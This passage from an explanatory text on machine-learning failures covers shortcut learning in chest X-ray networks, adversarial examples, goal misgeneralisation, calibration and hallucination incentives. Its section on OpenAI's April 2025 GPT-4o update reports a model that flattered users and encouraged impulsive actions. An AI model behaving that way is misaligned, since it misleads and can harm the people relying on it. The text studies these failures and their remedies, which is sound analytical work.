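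If the shape were right 99% of the time, it would add 4.60 and outweigh the background. The shape rule would then be best both in the test and in use. Photographs often contain enough information to identify the object, so a good rule usually exists, but training may fail to find it.

### Why gradient descent often favours the easier feature

A single sigmoid unit has two inputs, background and shape. The background is +3 for grass and −3 for sand. The shape is +0.5 for a cow and −0.5 for a camel, and this time it always identifies the animal correctly. The background is the easier feature only because its signal is larger. The derivative for a weight is the error times the input, so the background's weight gets larger updates.

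With both weights starting at zero, a learning rate of 0.1 and the whole dataset in each step, the unit follows the background after one step and is right 95% of the time. After roughly 950 steps, the shape outweighs the background and the unit gets the exceptions right. Validation accuracy stays at 95% until then, so early stopping based on accuracy would probably keep the background rule. If the background had agreed with every label, the shape's weight would never have caught up, because each of its updates would have been one sixth the size of the background's.

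Real networks can show the same preference in an extreme form. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) changed a single pixel in each training image, at the same position for all images in a category. Networks trained on these images did little better on unaltered images than untrained networks did. In 2020, Shah and colleagues joined images of digits to images of vehicles so that either half revealed the label. The trained networks relied entirely on the digits, and scrambling the vehicles did not change their accuracy.

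The 5% of exceptions should push a network towards using shape, because they have the highest loss. But a large network can lower that loss by memorising the 50 photographs, which doesn't help it recognise cows in new photographs taken on sand.

### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a network trained on medical images learns a different rule from the one intended. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They kept all of a patient's NIH or Mount Sinai images in the same set, and used the Indiana images only for testing. The scores are AUCs,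 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training images | New patients from the same source | Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources looked much better than the others, with an AUC of 0.931 on the combined images, but it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Much of the combined score came from telling the hospitals apart. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the images without pneumonia, so ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

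A network trained to identify where an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right were a strong clue. Removing them would not have hidden the source, because the network could identify it with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image, on average.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied only the link between hospital and disease. Each training group had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was 5% at both sources, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those sources and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from those sources but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

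The Indiana estimates are imprecise because that set had only 39 pneumonia cases; the 95% interval for 0.641 is 0.552 to 0.730. Pooling the data exaggerated the network's accuracy but did not obviously make the network worse, since in the main experiment the network trained on both sources also had the highest score in Indiana. Training at a single hospital would not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could always tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the ward group and 32.8% in the emergency group.

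The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. Many developers took their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. They built a second dataset from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, where they expected fewer such differences.

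DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same dataset. When each network was tested on the other dataset, the AUCs were 0.76 and 0.70, so about half of the advantage over chance was lost. Simpler networks showed the same drop. The drop also remained when an image counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so it is unlikely to have been caused by the labels meaning different things in the two datasets.

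To find the shortcuts, the researchers computed saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the output. The maps often highlighted text markers, image corners and the position of the shoulders as well as the lungs. The researchers then edited images to test whether such features changed the predictions. Replacing the left-right marker on one negative image with a marker from a positive image raised the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects.

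DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the performance that remained in the external test came from shortcuts. They showed that a shortcut could survive such a test, because features such as a patient's sex and position can be read from images in both datasets. The harm to patients was probably small. In a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave judged that such networks were rarely or never used in clinics, partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

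Careful data collection can avoid some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each detect one possible shortcut. Image sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The curated datasets could still contain other shortcuts. In 2024, Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people drank beer or ate refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, although a knee is very unlikely to show either directly.

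### Equal test scores, different behaviour

A developer could find the fault in the cow example by studying the training data, but chance also affects which rule a network learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out data. For example, if two inputs x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training and test example, the scores 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 2x₂ are identical on all of them, but they differ whenever x₁ and x₂ differ.

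The researchers trained 50 ResNets on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour.

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated images | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
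| Images with very low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Objects in unusual positions and settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 networks would typically be about half a point apart on ordinary images and 11 points apart on pixelated ones. A network's score on ordinary images hardly helped to predict how well it would handle pixelated ones. The networks' accuracies on ObjectNet were close, but two networks gave different answers for 51% of the images, compared with 16% on ImageNet.

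Broader pretraining helped but did not remove the problem. Thirty networks pretrained on 300 million images averaged 55.5% on pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but the standard deviation was 1.9 points on low-contrast images. All thirty started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in fine-tuning, so networks pretrained separately might have varied more.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in medical networks. Ten versions of a network for diabetic eye disease differed more from one another on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. The evidence was weaker for a network that classified skin conditions. Its accuracy on some skin types varied between versions, but only one of the four types examined showed more variation than chance would readily explain.

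### Small changes chosen to cause errors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed a photograph that a network had classified as a panda with 57.7% confidence. The network then classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

They explained this with a linear argument. Suppose a score is Σ w_i x_i and an attacker may change each input by at most ε. The most effective change adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts it from every input with a negative one. This raises the score by

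ε × Σ |w_i|

The retina network described earlier takes 150,528 inputs. If a linear unit had that many inputs and every weight were 0.01 or −0.01, changing each input by 0.007 in whichever direction raises the score would raise it by 10.5. That is enough to move a sigmoid's output from 0.7% to 99.6%. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.03. This is why networks can withstand random noise and still fail under a much smaller, deliberate change.

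A network of ReLU units is linear over small regions, so the argument carries over approximately. The attacker runs backpropagation one step further, to the inputs, and computes

x′ = x + ε × sign(∂L/∂x)

which raises the loss L while the weights stay fixed.

The linear argument doesn't fully explain why the same altered image often fools several networks with different weights. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the networks rely on the same features, which predict the category but which people cannot see. They slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training image until a network assigned it to a randomly chosen category, then labelled it with that category. A typical result looked to a person like a dog but was labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images was right on 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test images, compared with 10% for guessing. The alterations must therefore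 have contained information about real cats.

That finding does not cover every adversarial example. In a 2019 reply, Nakkiran constructed alterations that fooled a network but were no use for training a new one, so some adversarial examples are just errors in the learned function. In 2023, Li and colleagues found that the fragile features were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of images. These features may therefore be closer to shortcuts than to general properties of objects. Both accounts seem right for some examples, and researchers still dispute their relative importance.

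Training a network on adversarial examples makes it more resistant to them but less accurate on unaltered images. In 2017, Madry and colleagues reported that this training raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a strong attack from almost zero to 45.8%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from about 95% to 87.3%.

### An agent that ran past the coin

Like labels, the rewards used in reinforcement learning don't determine which rule a network learns. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, a network that chooses actions, on the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives the only reward, worth 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

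The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and going right had earned the same reward on every training level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new conditions but acts as if it had a goal other than the one its reward was meant to teach. By contrast, an agent that got stuck or ran into enemies would have failed for lack of skill.

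"Goal" here describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the agent wants anything. The coin still had some effect, since the agent collected it somewhat more often than it would have by bumping into an invisible coin. In a maze, an agent was trained to reach a yellow line, with a reward that never distinguished colour from shape. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

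Varying the training levels largely fixed the behaviour in CoinRun. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the levels made goal misgeneralisation much rarer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin through further training on the changed levels, without receiving any reward there. These results are encouraging, but the researchers already knew which two goals to separate.

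### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The reward used in training was itself part of the cause.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes. Reinforcement learning had used several reward signals, including whether answers were correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

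In an invented example, a candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight a and quality has weight 1 − a, the candid answer gets the higher combined score only when a is below one third. Starting from a = 0.25, either of two changes that each add 0.05 would leave the candid answer ahead, but together they raise a to 0.35, and training starts to favour the flattering answer.

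OpenAI ran several checks before the release:

- Offline evaluations, which score the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had research under way on related issues.
- In A/B tests, which compare versions on a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. These tests used ratings, preferences and usage patterns.
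- Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests could not independently check the new reward, because both depended on users' immediate approval. In the cow example, the test set fails in the same way, since it has the same backgrounds as the training set.

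By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each conversation, which reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, appeared on 29 April and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account on 2 May added details of the reward signals and the testers' doubts. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good, and to consider trials with volunteers before a release.

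In CoinRun, the researchers rewarded exactly what they wanted, but the agent learned something else. GPT-4o's reward partly favoured the unwanted behaviour, so more varied prompts with the same ratings would probably not have prevented it. OpenAI's explanation is credible, but the company published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed.

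### Do the remedies work?

The most direct remedy is varied data, which makes the shortcut a worse predictor of the label. Janizek said in the Physics World article *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that changing the data had a large effect on the networks, while changing their design had little. He and DeGrave recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases.

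When the data contain a few exceptions, developers can balance the groups. The cow example has four groups, of 475, 475, 25 and 25 photographs. Keeping 25 of each makes the background useless as a predictor but discards 90% of the data. Giving the exceptions 19 times the weight keeps all 1,000 photographs, but by the formula for weighted examples, they are equivalent to only about 190 equally weighted ones. The weights may also stop having an effect in a large network, as with importance weighting.

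More elaborate methods often do no better than these. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues introduced group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains mainly on whichever group currently has the highest loss. It greatly improved accuracy on the worst group when combined with strong measures against overfitting. But Idrissi and colleagues reported in 2021 that balancing the groups or categories matched the best specialised methods and was faster. For the related problem of generalising to new domains, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in 2020 that no method in their comparison across seven datasets beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than about one point.

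A repair that takes even less computation can work if the network has learned both the intended feature and the unintended one. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer on a small, balanced dataset. This matched or outperformed more complex methods on standard tests, so the hidden layers must already have represented the intended feature, and the last layer had given it too little weight.

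All of these group-based methods need someone to identify the shortcut or supply balanced examples. They fail for the first COVID-19 dataset because all its negative images come from the NIH and all its positive ones from the other source. Correcting a known shortcut may also help only on data like the training data. Yang and colleagues found in 2024 that removing demographic shortcuts made medical image networks fairer on such data, but that the advantage often disappeared at other hospitals.

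Interpretability checks can reveal a shortcut nobody has thought of, but a saliency map alone is weak evidence. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues showed that some methods produce similar maps even after the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. Maps are also hard to read when the clue is spread across the image, as it was in the NIH X-rays. A much stronger test is to edit the suspected feature and measure the change in the output, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers.

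Before examining a network's internal values, a developer can run a simple baseline that predicts the label from the suspected shortcut alone. Ranking the X-rays by hospital, without a neural network, gave an AUC of 0.861, which showed that most of the apparent success was possible without looking at the lungs. In 2020, Maguolo and Nanni blacked out most of the lungs in X-rays used for COVID-19 detection and still obtained results similar to those for complete images.

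## Does a network's confidence show when it is likely to be wrong?

A classifier's confidence is usually the softmax probability of its top category. The softmax formula does not tie this number to how often the network is right. A network that gives "cat" a score of 2 and "dog" a score of 0, its only two categories, has a confidence of 0.88 in "cat", even if the photograph shows a bus.

Training pushes the probabilities towards realistic values, up to a point. If 70% of a large group of indistinguishable inputs belong to one category, the average cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives that category 0.70. But a large network can tell its training examples apart and fit every label. It can then lower the training loss further by making its scores larger. Doubling scores of 2 and 0 to 4 and 0 raises the confidence from 0.88 to 0.98 and cuts the loss on a correct answer from 0.127 to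 0.018. Larger scores also raise the network's confidence on new inputs that it gets wrong.

### Calibration

A network is calibrated if, for every confidence p,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

so that 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Few answers in a test have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

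ECE = Σ_m (n_m/n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, n is the total, acc_m is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and conf_m is the bin's average confidence.

Suppose one bin holds 100 answers, each given with 90% confidence, and 70 of them are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 points, which is too large to be chance, since the margin of error for 70 out of 100 is about 9 points. If the other 900 answers in the test have no gap, the ECE is only 0.1 × 20 = 2 points, so the ECE can be low even when the model is badly overconfident in one bin.

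A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. If 2% of a clinic's patients are ill, a network that gives every patient a 2% probability of illness is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify who is ill. The Brier score, which penalises both poor calibration and failure to distinguish cases, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The overconfident bin, with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, scores 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. Giving all its answers 70% confidence would lower the score to 0.21, and giving right answers 100% and wrong ones 0% would lower it to 0.

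### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects confidence without retraining the network. It divides every score by a number T before softmax, as language models do when they sample tokens. For the scores 2 and 0:

- T = 1 gives e²/(e² + e⁰) = 0.88
- T = 2 gives e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73

The first category still has the higher score, so the chosen answer and the accuracy stay the same. The developer picks the T with the lowest cross-entropy on a validation set. With two categories, a T of about 2.6 would lower the 90% confidence in the example to 70%.

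Temperature scaling became well known through Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017). *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that the networks of the time were much more overconfident than older ones. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet, a small design from the 1990s. Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE to 1.3% and LeNet's to 2.0%. A more flexible correction, with about 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of one, overfitted the validation set and raised the ResNet's ECE to 25.5%.

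Overconfidence grew with depth and width, and was greater with batch normalisation and weaker weight decay. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved the cause. In one of their training runs, test error fell from 29% to 27% while cross-entropy on the test images got worse. A developer who chose the most accurate version would therefore have picked one with less reliable probabilities.

### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

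A temperature fitted on familiar inputs corrects only the gap between confidence and accuracy on those inputs. If snow cuts the accuracy of the answers in the example from 70% to 50%, their corrected confidence of 70% is again 20 points too high.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured accuracy and calibration on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. Both got worse as the distortion grew stronger. Temperature scaling kept the expected calibration error (ECE) low under mild distortion but not under strong distortion. With most methods, networks trained on handwritten digits still gave high-confidence predictions for images that weren't digits.

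Ensembles, which average the probabilities from several networks, held up better. The researchers trained ten networks from different random starting weights, although five gave most of the benefit. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks that do equally well on familiar images often disagree on unfamiliar ones, and averaging turns this disagreement into lower confidence. If three networks give a category probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.15, the average is 0.68. The drawback is that every network has to run on every input.

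In 2021, Minderer and colleagues reported that newer image networks, including vision transformers, were better calibrated than earlier ones and kept their calibration better under shift. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) also found a vision transformer better calibrated than a ResNet at every brightness level tested. But *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that the trend had not continued. ConvNeXt, a newer network, was 86.2% accurate on ImageNet with an ECE of 9.4%, while an older vision transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 3.8%.

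The newer networks were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. One likely reason is label smoothing, a common training technique that sets the target for the correct category slightly below 1. Underconfidence is often the safer fault in medicine, but it can mean that doctors review more cases than necessary.

The newer networks' underconfidence also made their calibration look better under shift. On ImageNetV2, the ECE of the three newer networks fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while that of the three older ones rose by 1.6 to 5.1. Shift lowers accuracy relative to confidence, which partly cancels the initial underconfidence. Temperature scaling removes that underconfidence, and for EVA, another of the newer networks, it raised the ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points at the two strongest levels of distortion. On four sets of medical images, convolutional networks,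 which slide small filters across the picture, were better calibrated than transformers among both older and newer networks, so developers cannot assume that ImageNet results will apply there.

### Abstention and coverage

Confidence can be useful even when it is badly calibrated, provided that wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. A system can then abstain below a threshold and pass those cases to a person. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. In an invented test of 1,000 cases:

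| Minimum confidence | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 800 | 40 | 80% | 5% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 10 | 50% | 2% |

With two categories, temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the cases by confidence. If the network answers a fixed share of cases, starting with the most confident, scaling therefore cannot reduce its error rate on them. But calibration does help in choosing how confident the network must be to answer. Chow showed in 1970 that the best rule is to answer only when the probability of being right exceeds a value set by how bad an error is compared with an abstention.

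### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set contains the correct label. For a 90% guarantee, a simple version works as follows:

1. The developer sets aside n labelled examples that the network has not trained on.
2. For each one, the program computes s = 1 − p, where p is the network's probability for the correct label.
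3. It sorts these values and takes the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the limit q.
4. For a new input, it returns every label with 1 − p no greater than q.

Conformal prediction uses a network's probabilities to choose a set of labels that is likely to include the correct one. For each of 99 labelled examples not used in training, let s be one minus the probability the network gave the correct label, and let q be the 90th smallest s. The set for a new example contains every label with a probability of at least 1 − q. If the new example comes from the same distribution, its s is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so the set has a 90% chance of containing the correct label. This holds even if the network's probabilities are poorly calibrated, but a poor network will produce large sets. If q is 0.8 and the network gives cat 0.70, lynx 0.25 and dog 0.05, the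 set is cat and lynx. A system might act automatically only when the set contains a single label.

The guarantee applies to the average over all inputs. If nine in ten of a hospital's patients are adults, the sets could contain the right label for 95% of the adults and only 45% of the children, and still reach 90% overall.

The guarantee no longer holds when the data change, because the new example's rank is not equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 100. If snow lowers the network's probabilities for the correct labels, more than 10% of new examples may have an s above q. In 2019, Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to restore the guarantee under a known covariate shift by applying importance weights to the examples.

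### When a certificate goes out of date

Developers can also certify that a system's answers are accurate enough at a chosen threshold. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, did this by testing the system on a fresh labelled sample. If the system answers n of the cases and gets E wrong, the threshold passes when

Σ_(k=0)^E C(n, k) αᵏ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≤ γ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. The left side is the chance of seeing E or fewer errors if the true error rate were α, the highest acceptable rate. With α = 10% and γ = 5%, the smallest sample that can pass is 29 answers with no errors, since 0.9²⁹ is 0.047.

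A good system needs a larger sample to pass reliably. If its true error rate is 5%, it needs 179 answers for an 80% chance of passing. Certifying 50 groups of users separately takes 450 answers per group, and if the error rate is 9%, 13,407 per group. High targets also reduce coverage. A 14-billion-weight language model that chose software tools correctly 83% of the time could cover 79% of requests at a target precision of 80%, but only 17% at a target of 90%. (Precision here means the share of accepted answers that are right.)

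After certification, Priye and colleagues changed the data. Their networks sorted requests to a digital assistant into categories, and 6.25% of the original requests were out of scope, meaning they fitted none of the assistant's functions. When the researchers raised that share to 30%, precision under the old thresholds fell to 75.3%, so about a quarter of the accepted answers were wrong, two and a half times the permitted share.

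The researchers tried several repairs, and also simulated a concept shift by turning some confident, correct answers into errors:

| Change in the data | Repair | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | Reweighting with the exact shares | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% out of scope | Reweighting with estimated shares | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Concept shift, 5% severity | New labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
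| Concept shift, 10% severity | New labels | No threshold passed | 0% |

Reweighting with the exact shares restored the 90% target but left more than half the requests unanswered. Reweighting with estimated shares, which a real service would usually have, left fewer requests unanswered but missed the target. Reweighting cannot correct for concept shift, so those cases needed new labels.

Monitoring was too slow to protect users. The monitor obtained labels for 5% of the traffic, and within 2,000 probes it detected a concept shift of 2.5% severity only 11.3% of the time. If each probe is one labelled request, the service would have handled 40,000 requests by then. The shifts were simulated in a single dataset, so the figures will differ elsewhere.

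### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Researchers measure a language model's confidence in two main ways. The first is to read the token probabilities directly from the softmax output. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the token "B" is the model's confidence in answer B. Token probabilities are harder to interpret for free text, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer but split the probability between them. The second way is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability of the token "yes".

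Stated confidence is a phrase in the answer, such as "I'm 90% sure". The model generates it like any other text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do.

Post-training can make either measure worse, because preference tuning and reinforcement learning, unlike cross-entropy, do not favour calibrated probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) also found that preference tuning raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9.3 percentage points in four families of small open models. *I-CALM* (2026) cites evidence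 that training on human preferences can also make a model's language more overconfident.

Leading models now vary widely in how reliable their stated confidence is. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a small private multiple-choice test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, and was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367, and its stated confidence was mostly either near 25% or above 80%. Two models beat the human tester, though one person is a weak baseline. Calibration generally improved with more reasoning and larger model size, but newer models were not always better.

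### Why language models give confident wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues call plausible falsehoods "hallucinations" and argue that they begin in pretraining, even if the training text contains no errors. Consider a classifier that has to separate valid statements from random false ones, using the model's own probability for each statement. If c is this classifier's error rate on an equal mix of both, then the share of errors in the text that the model generates is at least

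2c − V/F − δ

where V is the number of valid responses, F the number of plausible false ones, and δ a measure of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, so V/F is small. If the training text never mentions the birthday, the classifier can only guess, c is about one half, and nearly every date the model generates will be wrong.

The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of how many are missing from it. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get common facts wrong, such as Einstein's birthday.

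Their second argument is that post-training doesn't remove these errors because most tests reward guessing. These tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, which is never worse than abstaining. Suppose two models both know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One abstains on the rest, while the other guesses and gets 6 of the 30 right. The guesser scores 76 to the other's 70, although it also gives 24 wrong answers. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

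They propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.5, a mistake costs 1 point, so the guesser would score 76 − 24 = 52 and the model that abstains would score 70. A peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

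OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucination is avoidable because a model can abstain. For example, a program that looks up a fixed list of facts and otherwise returns "I don't know" makes no such errors, although it would be a poor model of ordinary text. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), seems to support the opposite view, but its result concerns models that match the distribution of their training text.

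It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from benchmarks, because the argument about scoring establishes that an incentive to guess exists but does not measure its share of the errors. Leaderboard scores influence which versions developers keep but do not change any weights. Reinforcement learning changes the weights directly, and a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise creates the same incentive to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that reward models can favour confident answers whether or not they are correct.

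Changing the reward seems to help. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

Models differ greatly in how often they abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on invented species of microbes and allowed them to answer "NA". Overall, the models made up an answer 33.6% of the time, but the rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for a small Llama model. The larger GPT-5 did slightly worse than GPT-5 nano, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. However, a model that always answered "NA" would have had a perfect score on this test.

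Stating a threshold in the prompt is less effective than the proposal suggests. According to Moon, the four leading models in the *Nature* paper abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored worse than if they had never answered. Moon then tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate slightly, by 0.8 percentage points. The threshold had little effect even when the prompt gave the probability that the model's answer was correct.

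A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, recalibrated that probability on labelled questions, and accepted the answer only if the recalibrated probability exceeded the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, with calibration questions from the same source as the test, this scored better than letting the models decide with the "I abstain" line. At a threshold of 0.75, with calibration questions from a different trivia set, it scored worse than the models' own decisions.

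## How can the serving system spoil the answers of a sound model?

The serving system is the software and hardware that prepare the inputs, run the network and return its answers. A fault in any of these steps can make the answers worse, even though the weights are the same ones that passed the tests.

### Inputs prepared in two different ways

A network accepts any list of numbers of the right length, so a mistake in preparing the input often produces no error message. Suppose a hospital trains a network on blood glucose in millimoles per litre, with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. A normal reading of 5.5 enters the network as (5.5 − 6)/2 = −0.25. If a second hospital records glucose in milligrams per decilitre, the same blood gives a reading of 99, which enters the network as 46.5. This is far outside the range of the training data, but the network still returns a probability.

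Category codes can be wrong even when every value looks normal. A training program might number departments alphabetically, with emergency as 0, outpatients as 1 and surgery as 2. If the hospital adds a cardiology department and the serving program builds a new list, cardiology becomes 0 and every other code moves up by one. The network then processes emergency patients as if they were outpatients.

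A resized image depends on the method used to resize it. When a program halves the size of a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, averaging neighbouring pixels produces an even grey, while keeping every second pixel produces solid black or solid white. In a photograph of the retina, a bleed a pixel or two wide could fade under the first method and disappear under the second.

For language models, the equivalent risk lies in the chat template, the pattern of markers that separates the messages and shows who wrote each one. If the server uses a different template from the one used in post-training, or leaves out the marker that opens the model's turn, the network receives a sequence unlike those it was trained on and may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

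A test on stored examples usually misses such faults because the training program prepares those examples. In 2017, Baylor and colleagues at Google reported that a few input features for a model in the Google Play app store were always present in the training data but always missing from the logs of live requests. In an A/B test, correcting this difference alone produced a 2% rise in the rate at which visitors to the store's main page installed apps, though that figure measures a business result rather than accuracy.

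### Why the same weights can give different outputs

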